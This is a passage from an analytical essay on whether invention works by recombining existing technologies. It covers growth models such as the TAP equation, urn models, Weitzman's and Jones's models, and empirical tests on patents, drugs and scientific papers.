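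Koppl and colleagues fitted this model to estimates of inflation-adjusted world output from AD 1 to 2015. Of its nine parameters, three come from the economics literature: a capital share of one third, a saving rate of 25 per cent and annual wear of 6 per cent (they also tried zero wear). Two more are the world's output and population in AD 1. The other four govern invention: the number of goods at the start, an overall probability of success, and two numbers that set how likely combinations of each size are to work. One of those two numbers, like the overall probability, only scales all the success rates up or down together, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other, which in effect leaves three free quantities.

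The model's curve roughly follows two thousand years of output, which looks impressive with so few free quantities, but some of its shape comes from the population data. Koppl and colleagues used historical estimates of population rather than modeling it. These estimates rise from 170 million to more than 7 billion, with most of the increase in the last two centuries. In the model, a larger population raises output regardless of what happens to technology.

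The number of goods, M, is also hard to take literally. The fitted curves start with 50 or 88 different goods worldwide in AD 1, but Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman estimate that people had several hundred kinds of stone tool more than 15,000 years ago and thousands of kinds of tool in ancient Mesopotamia. M therefore seems to be an index of technology that Koppl and colleagues scaled to fit, and nobody has measured the success rates that go with it.

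A more general objection is that many models produce a long plateau and then a sudden rise. Any feedback that makes growth increase more than in proportion to the stock can produce this pattern. Bellina and colleagues, for example, fitted the growth of world population with an equation based on pairs of people having children. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that economists already had models in which stagnation gives way to growth, but reply that those models lack a clear mechanism for technological change. Steel and colleagues concede that the output curve could also have come from a rate of invention that was low for centuries and then rose over 100 to 200 years because of outside changes such as mass production and international travel.

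The fit therefore shows that combination could have produced the Industrial Revolution, but hardly counts as evidence that it did. A takeoff a thousand years later would also have been consistent with the basic mechanism, because any success rate above zero eventually produces one. Separate evidence on how often attempted combinations work, and whether that rate stayed constant, would be much more informative than another curve that fits. Koppl and colleagues also say that the takeoff happened in England largely by accident, but their model can't test this because it treats the world as a single economy.

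The same problem affects attempts to predict the next explosion. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors extrapolated world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth started to slow within about a decade. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, estimated a singularity in 2027 from recent American patent counts, but warned that deciding which years to include was far from simple. Bellina and colleagues imagine Charlemagne and Napoleon making such forecasts. Charlemagne, using population data up to AD 800, would have put the singularity about 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have put it about 30 years ahead.

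### Drawing novelties from an urn

Other models also have an expanding adjacent possible but no explosion. Tria and colleagues start with an urn of coloured balls. Drawing a ball stands for doing something, such as using a word or playing a song. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with ρ extra balls of the same colour, so familiar things become more likely. If the colour has never been drawn before, ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn also go in, representing the possibilities that the novelty opens up.

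When ρ is larger than ν, the number of different colours drawn after N draws grows roughly as:

N^(ν/ρ)

If ν is half of ρ, for example, a hundred times as many draws give only ten times as many novelties. This slowing is called Heaps' law, and it also appears in books, where new words become rarer as the text goes on. When ν is larger than ρ, novelties grow in proportion to the number of draws, but never faster.

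Tria and colleagues found the slowing pattern in data on words in texts, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags on photographs and bookmarks. Related novelties also appeared closer together in time than in shuffled versions of the data, which suggests that one new thing does lead to another. However, most of these things were new only to a particular person or text, which is very different from inventing a new technology.

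The expansion of the urn matters even though novelty slows down. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an earlier urn model in which one novelty doesn't trigger another. The number of novelties in that model grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, much more slowly than under Heaps' law. An urn that contains every colour from the start doesn't reproduce the observed patterns either, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018).

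This only appears to contradict the TAP equation, because an urn model has one draw per step and so describes how many novelties people get for a given number of attempts. In the TAP equation, the number of attempts grows explosively along with the number of combinations. If people somehow made enough extra attempts each year, novelties could appear faster over time even as each attempt became less likely to produce one.

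Kauffman has a different complaint, that the urn's colours never combine. A red ball may lead to an orange one and the orange to a blue one, but red and blue can't produce anything together. Tria and colleagues agree that they don't model how recombination works.

### A test on Swedish companies

Taalbi tried to bring combination and the urn model together. In his framework, an organisation develops new products by combining kinds of knowledge it already has. If it could search all these combinations, its rate of innovation would grow more than in proportion to its past innovations, and in the long run one organisation would dominate. If limited money and skill let it search only a small part of them, its rate would grow at most in proportion to its past innovations.

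He tested this on new products from the Swedish engineering industry between 1908 and 2016. An organisation with twice as many past innovations tended to produce new ones about twice as fast. The share of entirely new types of product within organisations also fell over time, as Heaps' law predicts. If the whole industry followed the same proportional rule, its growth would be exponential, with no singularity.

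The results fit the accumulation claim, since organisations with more past innovations produced more new ones. But a large or well-run company would probably produce many innovations in both periods even if the earlier ones contributed nothing to the later ones.

### When components age

The basic TAP equation treats every surviving item as equally useful, however old it is. Solé and colleagues asked what happens if old inventions gradually drop out of use as components. They measured an invention's age by the number of inventions that had followed it.

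In one version, usefulness falls with age according to a power law, age^(−γ), so that very old inventions still contribute a little. The number of usable components then grows as N^(1−γ), where N is the total number of inventions. If each new invention combines k components, a singularity occurs only when:

k > 1 / (1 − γ)

With no ageing, γ is 0 and combining pairs of components is enough to produce a singularity. If γ is 0.5, a stock a hundred times larger has only ten times as many usable components. Pairs then produce exponential growth, and a singularity requires combinations of at least three components.

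In the other version, usefulness falls exponentially with age, so old inventions soon become almost useless. Growth at first seems to be heading for a singularity, but eventually each new component only replaces one that has become obsolete. The usable stock then stops growing, and inventions arrive at a constant rate. That seems too pessimistic for technology as a whole, because engineers still build with wheels. It is more plausible for something like software, where old components often stop working with current systems.

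Growth can also run out of resources. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) added an upper limit on the number of items and a resource that invention uses up. When the resource renewed quickly, the model still produced a takeoff, which then levelled off. With slower renewal, items and resources rose and fell in cycles, and with even slower renewal, the stock of items collapsed. These results show that a sudden takeoff need not continue to a singularity, but they don't indicate which outcome is likely, because Andrecut chose the model's numbers for illustration.

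### What the explosion depends on

The TAP equation allows any set of items to combine, but real components are less compatible than that. An adapter trained for one language model, for example, won't normally work with an unrelated one. Low success rates in the equation can account for many failures, but they don't capture this kind of restriction. If each component fits only twenty others however large the stock becomes, the number of workable pairs grows in proportion to the stock. The rate of invention does too, so the stock grows exponentially.

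The equation also keeps the success rate for each size of combination constant as the stock grows, so a pair has the same chance of working whether there are ten goods or ten billion. This doesn't match Steel and colleagues' description of the rates as reflecting how hard it is to find useful combinations among a growing number of goods. Doubling a large stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If the success rate halved with each doubling, growth would be exponential, and if it fell to a quarter, the stock would gain about the same number of items at every step.

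Finally, the equation doesn't limit the number of inventors. To get from 127 items to 10^38 in one step, people would have to try about 10^38 combinations. If eight billion people each tested one combination per second, they would need nearly fifty billion times the age of the universe. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but leave it for future work. Economists' models had already included limits on processing ideas.

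Engineers don't need to try every combination, because they can often tell which ones are worth testing. But even if their judgement were perfect and every test succeeded, the number of tests people can run would still limit how fast technology can grow.

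## What keeps combination from producing runaway economic growth?

Economists were working on the limits to testing well before the TAP equation appeared. They needed to explain why, if combination drives growth, American income per person has grown at a fairly stable rate since 1870 rather than accelerating. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argued that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn those ideas into a usable form.

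Martin Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones. In the simplest version of his model, researchers cross ideas in pairs. They can then cross each successful result with every other idea. His example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as a light bulb filament before he found one that worked. Other people could then build the bulb into desk lamps and headlights.

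### More pairs than money

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on economic models of innovation, gives an example in which a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs work, testing them all adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, so the second round adds about 60 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for the first few rounds, but the sixth has 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million.

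If each test costs a million dollars, the sixth round would cost less than a tenth of the United States' output in 2020, which was about $21 trillion, and the seventh would cost about seven years' output. If the country spends 5 per cent of its output on research, it can test about a million pairs a year and get about 10,500 new ideas, whether 153 million pairs are untested or 153 billion.

Growth continues past this point because new ideas raise output, and 5 per cent of a larger output pays for more tests. The stock of ideas then grows exponentially, rather than at an ever-increasing percentage rate.

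Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's model in a form that makes the change from one regime to the other easy to see:

new ideas per year = s × Y / Φ(A)

Here Y is output, s is the share spent on research, and Φ(A) is the expected cost of a successful idea when the stock of ideas is A. Spending more on a single pair raises its chance of success, but with diminishing returns. When untried pairs are plentiful, researchers can spread their money over many of them, so the cost of a success falls towards a floor. Once the cost is near that floor, more pairs barely lower it.

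Weitzman assumed that research gets a fixed share of output. Tsur and Zemel let people choose the share that serves them best over time, and found that it settles at a constant level in a growing economy. But an economy grows in the long run only if the return on investment exceeds people's impatience to consume and it starts with enough capital. Otherwise research eventually stops, and the economy stagnates with an enormous number of pairs still untried.

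Steady growth also depends on the cost of a successful idea staying near its minimum. In Weitzman's analysis, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they accumulate, and it can become infinite in a finite time if they become easier to combine.

### How much does existing knowledge help?

Economists often describe these possibilities with a knowledge production function:

new knowledge per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

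L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge, and δ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the new knowledge. But λ may be lower because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which Charles Jones (2021) calls "stepping on toes" in *Recipes and Economic Growth*.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is negative, each new idea takes more work because earlier researchers have already found the easiest ones, an effect economists call fishing out. If φ is positive, each researcher produces more as knowledge grows because they can build on what others have found.

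A positive φ is enough for the accumulation claim but not for self-sustaining exponential growth. If φ is 0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge raises each researcher's output by only about 41 per cent. With a fixed number of researchers, knowledge grows for ever, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. That rate can stay constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The long-run growth rate of knowledge is λ × n / (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year.

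If φ is exactly 1, doubling the stock of knowledge doubles each researcher's output, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates. If φ is 2, each doubling of knowledge takes half as long as the one before, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. φ is about 2 when people can test every pair in the stock, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the stock.

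Weitzman's steady growth corresponds to a φ of 1. In his model, a successful idea costs about the same amount of output in the long run. Wages rise along with output, so if the population is constant, a fixed share of output always pays for the same number of researchers, who keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. Economists have tested this prediction.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

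*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate research achieves divided by the number of researchers. Research productivity should stay constant if φ and λ are both 1. The paper estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in seed breeding and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms in the study.

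Individual cases could mislead if people escape diminishing returns by inventing new kinds of product, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined the whole American economy. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity growth had fallen by less than half, so most of the decline in research productivity came from the increase in research effort.

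"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage, so each idea represents a larger absolute gain than the last. By the paper's own account, a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentator finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. By the commentator's count, chips had gone through 25 doublings and were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add over 30 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first had.

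The two descriptions are consistent. If λ is 1, an 18-fold increase in researchers over 25 doublings implies a φ of about 0.83. Earlier progress in chips helped later researchers a great deal, but not enough for a constant number of them to keep up the pace. If λ is lower because researchers got in each other's way, φ is closer to 1. The chip industry is therefore good evidence for the accumulation claim and evidence against runaway growth, at least if transistor density is a reasonable measure of what the industry knew.

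A more recent challenge separates finding ideas from profiting from them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed patenting by American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also tended to have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth after accounting for their patents declined, which suggests the slowdown may lie outside research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests ideas might just be harder to sell.

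Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can change what they patent. Still, the findings weaken the argument that slow growth means research is running out of ideas. The figures from Bloom and colleagues show fairly convincingly that growth now takes more research than it used to, but they don't show whether the extra effort goes into finding ideas or getting people to use them.

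### What one researcher can know

One explanation for falling research productivity is the burden of knowledge, the idea that researchers need more and more training to reach the frontier of their field before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones made this argument in 2009, documenting that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were generally getting larger.

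The burden matters especially for combination, because a researcher can't combine ideas without knowing about them. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas and each researcher can master 100. The 1,000 ideas form 499,500 pairs, but one researcher can see only 4,950 of them, or about 1 per cent. If the number of ideas doubles, the number of pairs roughly quadruples, while the researcher still sees 4,950. Ten specialists who divide the original 1,000 ideas see only about a tenth of the pairs, because the rest join ideas from different specialties.

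Teams can recover some of these combinations. Two specialists who each know 100 ideas, with no overlap, can see 19,900 pairs together, about twice as many as they see separately, if they understand each other well enough. Encapsulation also reduces how much people need to know, since an engineer can use an amplifier without knowing how it works inside. But the engineer still has to know that amplifiers exist and what they can do.

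### Only the best recipe counts

In Weitzman's model, an idea is either useful or useless. But people valued the light bulb because it was better than the candle, not because it gave them a second source of light. Charles Jones therefore treats ideas as recipes that vary in quality, and assumes that for each purpose people use only the best recipe they have found.

With N ingredients there are 2^N possible recipes, counting the empty one and those with a single ingredient. Most of them are bad. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations like this in an early seminar, George Akerlof is said to have replied, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Growth therefore depends on how rare very good recipes are, that is, on the upper tail of the distribution of recipe quality.

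Samuel Kortum had already built a model in 1997 in which only the best idea counts, though it didn't include combinations. Researchers draw ideas at random from a Pareto distribution, whose thick tail means that extremely good ideas are not very rare. Suppose the chance that an idea is better than x is 1/x². Finding an idea twice as good as the current best then takes four times as many draws as finding one that matches it, however good the current best is. If the number of draws grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best idea.

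In a thin-tailed distribution, excellent ideas are much rarer. For example, if each extra unit of quality halves the number of recipes that reach it, half of all recipes score above 1, a quarter above 2, and one in 1,024 above 10. The best score after 1,024 draws is therefore about 10. Quadrupling the number of draws raises it only to about 12, and quadrupling them again raises it to about 14. If the number of draws grows exponentially, the best score rises by the same amount each period, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

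Combining ingredients produces enough recipes to make up for the thin tail in their quality. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and about one recipe in that many scores above 10, so the best scores about 10. Twenty ingredients make 1,048,576 recipes, and about one in that many scores above 20. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

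The exact relation depends on the tail of the quality distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution, very good recipes are rarer still. About half of new recipes beat the current best when it is at the mean, about one in six when it is one standard deviation above, and fewer than one in three million when it is five above. The quality of the best recipe then rises only with the square root of N, so doubling the number of ingredients raises it by about 41 per cent. Growth is still exponential, but at half the rate.

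In Jones's model, N is the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. It follows the knowledge production function with φ below 1, so growth stays exponential only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Jones accepts that new ideas could become ingredients themselves, but this makes no difference to the model because there are already so many potential recipes that the limit is people's capacity to evaluate them. His model therefore makes combination essential to economic growth without relying on the accumulation claim.

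### A test on patents and papers

Kortum's model and Jones's predict different numbers of useful ideas. If researchers have drawn K ideas at random, the next one has on average a one-in-K chance of beating them all. In Kortum's model, the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, so the number of ideas that beat all earlier ones stays the same from year to year. This fits the patent record, since the United States granted American inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985.

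In Jones's model, each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Doubling a large collection of recipes produces about 0.69 new records (recipes better than all earlier ones) on average, however large the collection is. If twice as many researchers evaluate twice as many ingredients, they find twice as many records, so the yearly number grows with the number of researchers. Each new record is a smaller percentage improvement than those before it.

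By 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to American inventors. Legal changes after 1980 may account for part of the growth in patents. But Jones found that patents had increased in 121 of 129 classes of technology between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge that followed those changes. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970, depending on the database.

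He also looked at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Their number increased more than twentyfold over about a century, whereas Kortum's model implies a constant flow. The increase was uneven, with a steep drop during the Second World War and little change between 1950 and 1980.

These data favour Jones over Kortum, but they are a weaker test of combination itself, because any model in which a growing number of researchers makes ever smaller improvements would predict the same rise. Distinguishing the number of ideas from their size might also partly reconcile Bloom and colleagues with Fort and colleagues, because in Jones's model patents per researcher can stay constant while growth per researcher keeps falling.

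### Who tastes all the recipes?

In Jones's model, researchers must evaluate a huge number of recipes. Adding a twenty-first ingredient to twenty creates more than a million new recipes, and adding a hundred-and-first to a hundred creates about 10^30. Jones argues that this is feasible because people can quickly discard bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, and need to spend time only on the good ideas. He points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play.

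This is true of chess, but it doesn't fit the model well. Jones assumes that the quality of each recipe is independent of all the others. Under that assumption, knowing that chicken soup is good and chicken sorbet is bad gives a cook no information about chicken ice cream, and the only way to judge it is to make it. Real cooks and engineers can skip most combinations because similar ones tend to turn out similarly. Jones mentions such correlations as a useful extension and thinks his result would probably still hold if they fade quickly, but he leaves open what happens when they are strong.

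According to the psychohistory essay, growth would slow down if every recipe cost something to test, as every pair does in Weitzman's model. The number of tests could then grow only as fast as the research budget, and even an exponentially growing budget is not enough to offset a thin tail. The essay also describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which researchers become less able to search the possibilities as the number of possibilities grows. Growth slows in that model too, but it never stops.

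### Explosive, steady or slowing

Even if people could evaluate every recipe at no cost, growth need not speed up. Jones calculated growth under other distributions of recipe quality, assuming the number of ingredients grows exponentially. With a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, very good recipes are common enough that the growth rate keeps rising. With a Gompertz distribution, they are so rare that doubling the ingredients only adds a fixed amount to the best quality. Growth is then linear, so its percentage rate falls towards zero.

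The number of recipes is the same in all these cases, so the fact that possible combinations multiply faster than components doesn't by itself imply that growth will accelerate. That conclusion needs further assumptions about how good the best combinations are and how easily people can find them. A century of steady growth is therefore not evidence against the view that new technologies arise by combining existing ones.

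## Do patents, papers and drugs show that invention is recombination?

Jones tested his model with patent counts, which can't show whether inventors worked by combining existing things. To find that out, researchers need a record of what went into each invention. They have used the codes that patent offices assign to inventions, the chemical groups in drug molecules, and the reference lists of scientific papers.

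### Two centuries of American patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treated the US patent office's classifications as components, as Fleming and Sorenson had. It studied patents from 1790 to 2010 using about 161,000 technology codes, each consisting of one of 474 classes and a narrower subclass. Code 505/160, for example, covers superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used for measuring or testing.

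Suppose one patent carries codes A and B. A second patent with A and B repeats that combination. A third with C, D and E has a new combination, and may also introduce codes that no earlier patent had.

Youn and colleagues found that 77 per cent of patents carried at least two codes. The share with only one code has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent. About 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination of codes and the rest repeated an old one, and this split stayed much the same for almost two hundred years.

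Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, combinations and codes grew exponentially together. After that, new codes became much rarer, while patents and combinations kept growing in step. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

Inventors have plenty of combinations left to try. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, and the United States had granted only about eight million patents by 2010. Yet 40 per cent of patents repeat an earlier combination, which would almost never happen if inventors chose at random from so many possibilities. A few codes appear very often and most appear rarely, and older codes don't clearly appear more often than newer ones.

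Many patents combine closely related technologies. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had all of them in one class. This share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, but began to rise around 1970 and has returned to about half. Even the patent on the recombinant DNA technique, a foundation of genetic engineering, has 20 of its 24 codes in a single class.

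### Who draws up the codes?

The main weakness of this evidence is that patent offices draw up the codes and examiners assign them. The codes exist to help examiners check whether an invention is new, so they cover only the features that make it new. A patent on an improved radio doesn't need a code for every circuit inside it.

The 60 per cent figure also depends on how finely the office divides technology. Many more patents would repeat an earlier combination if it used only the 474 classes, and nearly every combination would be new if it gave every alloy and every shape of screw its own code. The steadiness of the split is more informative than its level, but it is also ambiguous, because the average number of codes per patent has slowly risen and a longer list is less likely to match an earlier one exactly.

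The slowdown in new codes is harder to trust. To keep the classification consistent, the patent office also applies each new code to earlier patents that fit, so a code created in 1980 can first appear in the data in 1850. Some recent technologies may not have their own codes yet. Both effects make new components look rarer in recent times than they were.

Youn and colleagues report that about 150,000 codes had already appeared by the late nineteenth century. It seems more likely that examiners, looking back, can recognise many modern functions in old devices than that more than nine-tenths of the components in modern patents are older than the aeroplane, as a literal reading would imply.

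Patent examiners' experience is consistent with the evidence from the codes. According to *Combinational inventions*, an article from the European Patent Office, examiners report that discoveries of wholly unknown technologies are rather rare. This evidence is anecdotal, and people whose job is to fit inventions into existing categories may be inclined to see them as not wholly new.

### Learning what fits together

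A successful combination can help later inventors by showing that its parts work together, but it also leaves them one fewer unused idea. Clancy (2018), in *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, measured both effects in more than 80 years of American patents. Clancy treated 13,517 patent classifications as components and followed 10,000 different sets of three.

After inventors patented a combination of A, B and C, patents that shared two of the three components, such as A, B and D, became more common, which suggests that inventors learned from the earlier combination. Patents with exactly the same three became less common, which suggests fishing out, meaning that inventors were using up the good ideas for that combination. Matthew Clancy used patent renewal data to check that changes in demand did not explain the pattern. He estimates that learning had the larger effect.

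This is better evidence for the accumulation claim than a general rise in patenting, because it follows what happened after particular combinations. However, it shows knowledge accumulating about which parts fit together. The patents don't show that anyone built the earlier invention into the later one.

Clancy's other study from the same year, *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, is less encouraging about the future. It found that patents had made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s. Its estimates suggest that inventors exhaust a field unless they keep discovering new connections. The number of later patent applications that each patent prompted has also gradually fallen since the 1940s, which fits the evidence that research productivity has declined.

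This can be consistent with the steady 60 per cent that Youn and colleagues found, because a combination can be new even if every pair in it is old. If earlier patents have joined A with B, B with C, and A with C, the first patent to join all three makes a new combination without a new pair. As patents carry more codes, inventors can keep making new combinations from familiar pairs.

Unfamiliar combinations are also riskier. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, found that inventors who experimented with new components and combinations produced inventions that were less useful on average. But their results varied more, so they had more failures and more breakthroughs.

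A made-up example shows how unfamiliar combinations can be worse on average but produce more breakthroughs. Suppose the quality of each kind of combination follows a bell curve. Familiar combinations average 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, and unfamiliar ones average 8 with a standard deviation of 6. About one familiar combination in 2,300 scores above 20, compared with one unfamiliar combination in 44. An inventor who loses little by discarding failures may therefore do well to try unfamiliar parts, while a firm that can afford only one attempt has good reason to stick to what it knows.

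### The ingredients of allergy drugs

Researchers can list the parts of a drug molecule without relying on a patent examiner's judgement. A typical small-molecule drug has a carbon backbone and attached functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how the drug acts in the body. The painkiller paracetamol, for instance, has a ring of carbon atoms with two functional groups, an amide and a hydroxyl.

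In *Innovation through Recombination* (2025), Songyuan Teng used software to identify the functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergy drugs that firms had patented between 1990 and 2010. The drugs contained 1,044 different groups. Teng classed a drug as novel if it had a group that no earlier drug in the data had. A drug was a recombination if all its groups were known but its developer had never used them together, and a refinement if its developer had used them together before.

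Over the whole period, 79 per cent of new drugs were recombinations, 13 per cent were novel and about 8 per cent were refinements. The novel share fell from 20 per cent in 1990 to 8 per cent in 2010, while the share of recombinations rose from 68 to 82 per cent. Firms continued to patent roughly 650 drugs a year.

The 79 per cent includes combinations that were new to a firm even though a rival had already used them. If only combinations new to the whole market count, the figure falls to 65 per cent. The decline in novelty may also be partly an artefact of the database's limited coverage before 1985, because some groups that seemed new in the early 1990s may have appeared in older drugs missing from it.

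A bigger problem for the origin claim is that chemists commonly design drugs by keeping a core structure and swapping or adding functional groups to make the drug more potent or better absorbed. A firm that replaces one group on an existing molecule is modifying a single ancestor. Teng's method still counts the result as a recombination if the firm hadn't used that set of groups before. The 79 per cent therefore includes some of the gradual change that Arthur contrasts with combination.

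Teng's comparison of firms is more informative about accumulation. Among firms with the same number of earlier drugs, those that had used twice as many functional groups tended to patent about 84 per cent more new drugs over the next five years, though the estimate is imprecise. Firms that knew many groups mostly recombined their own, while less experienced firms borrowed more from others. These patterns fit the idea that a stock of known ingredients helps firms invent, but having unusually good chemists could also lead a firm to explore more groups and produce more drugs.

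New groups remained valuable even as they became rarer. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group drew a larger stock-market response and more citations from later patents than those without one. This is compatible with Fleming's lower average for unfamiliar combinations, because the comparison leaves out the many candidates that failed before reaching trials.

The shares above come from counting actual drugs, but Teng's estimate of how important recombination is for growth comes from an economic model, which he calibrated to the same market. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 per cent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The fall to zero depends heavily on the assumption that firms become more and more likely to discover ingredients that another firm already has. If new ingredients keep getting harder to find and firms can't recombine the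 old ones, growth has to stop. The 80 per cent is much less certain than the 79 per cent because nobody has observed an industry without recombination.

### Do unusual combinations make breakthroughs?

For science, the usual evidence is the list of references at the end of a paper. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and three co-authors examined 17.9 million papers to see which journals they cited together. They compared the number of times each pair of journals appeared together with the number expected by chance:

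z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If two journals would be cited together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, but are actually cited together 40 times, z is −3 and the pair is atypical. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* that papers with atypical pairs tended to receive more citations, especially when most of their other references were conventional.

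Citations show that other researchers used a paper, but not that it changed their field. In a second paper, Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, argue that breakthroughs come from displacing a dominant idea. They measure this with the disruption index:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, because later researchers cited it without also citing the rival model it replaced. The 2001 draft of the human genome, which extended existing knowledge, scores slightly below zero.

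Across 41 million papers, those with more atypical references tended to be less disruptive. This held in every broad field, period and team size. Disruptive papers also tended to be on the same topic as their most-cited reference. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, for example, cited Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and standard textbooks, as any young logician would have, but it changed what readers meant by computation.

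A similar result holds for patents. In *The double-edged sword of recombination*, Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili used the text of 2,384 American nanotechnology patents to find those that started new topics. These patents came more often from searching within a field than from joining distant fields.

Li and colleagues also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. When the later version drew on more unusual sources, its disruption score tended to fall. This rules out the explanation that some scientists prefer unusual sources and others prefer to disrupt. But revisions often add references, and one work went from 11 in its conference version to 47 in the journal. Each extra reference is another work that later papers might cite alongside this one, which lowers the disruption score even if the idea is unchanged.

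They tried another measure of novelty, the greatest distance between any two fields that a paper cites, and got the same negative relationship. But that distance also tends to grow as a paper cites more works, so the length of reference lists could still explain some of the relationship.

The evidence from individual breakthroughs is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked twenty scientists to name disruptive papers and found that the ten named most often had high disruption scores, which mainly shows that the index matches what scientists mean by "disruptive". One of the ten, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks, was also among the most atypical 1 per cent of all papers, so a paper can be both disruptive and atypical.

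Li and colleagues concluded in their earlier paper that methods are harder to displace than theories, but found in their later one that highly cited theories keep their position longer than methods. Both studies analyse the same 41 million papers, so they are not independent evidence for the displacement argument. Their disagreement suggests that some of the results depend on the choice of measure.

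Displacement is compatible with recombination, because a new idea or device can come from combining existing ones and still replace the one before it. The turbojet, for example, combined known kinds of component and then displaced the piston engine in most large aircraft. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. Their results count against the narrower belief that combining more distant ideas makes a breakthrough more likely.

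### Predicting the next combination

If new combinations follow a pattern, some of them should be predictable. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on European patents, treating each technology code as a word. The model learned to represent each code by the language inventors used around it, so the researchers could measure how similarly inventors wrote about two technologies that no patent had yet combined.

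In 2006, the language for pairs of codes that would first appear together in 2023 was already more similar than for random pairs, and it grew steadily more similar until then. The researchers then used patents from 2019 to 2023 to rank pairs that had never appeared together, and checked the ranking against patents from 2024 that the model had not seen. Given one pair that combined and one that didn't, the model ranks the pair that combined higher about 94 per cent of the time.

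That is impressive, but it doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the model's predictions come true. Fenoaltea and colleagues counted a pair as an innovation only if the two appeared together far more often than chance would explain. About one pair in 20,000 met this test, or about 1,000 of the 20 million pairs in their data for 2011 to 2015. A model with this accuracy might identify 800 of the 1,000 while also flagging a tenth of the other pairs, or about two million. Only one flagged pair in 2,500 would then succeed. That is eight times better than picking pairs at random, and the pairs at the top of the ranking may do better still, but a firm would have many false leads to check.

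The accuracy implies that inventors' choices are far from random, as the reuse of old combinations in American patents also suggests. But it doesn't show why the language converges. Inventors in two fields may be learning from each other or working on the same need.

The model can also rank only pairs of existing codes, and the 7,200 codes used in the study are fairly broad. It can't predict a component that doesn't have a code yet, or what invention a pair will produce. It therefore doesn't refute Kauffman's view that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance, since he meant things that nobody can name yet.

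### Which of the four claims can these records test?

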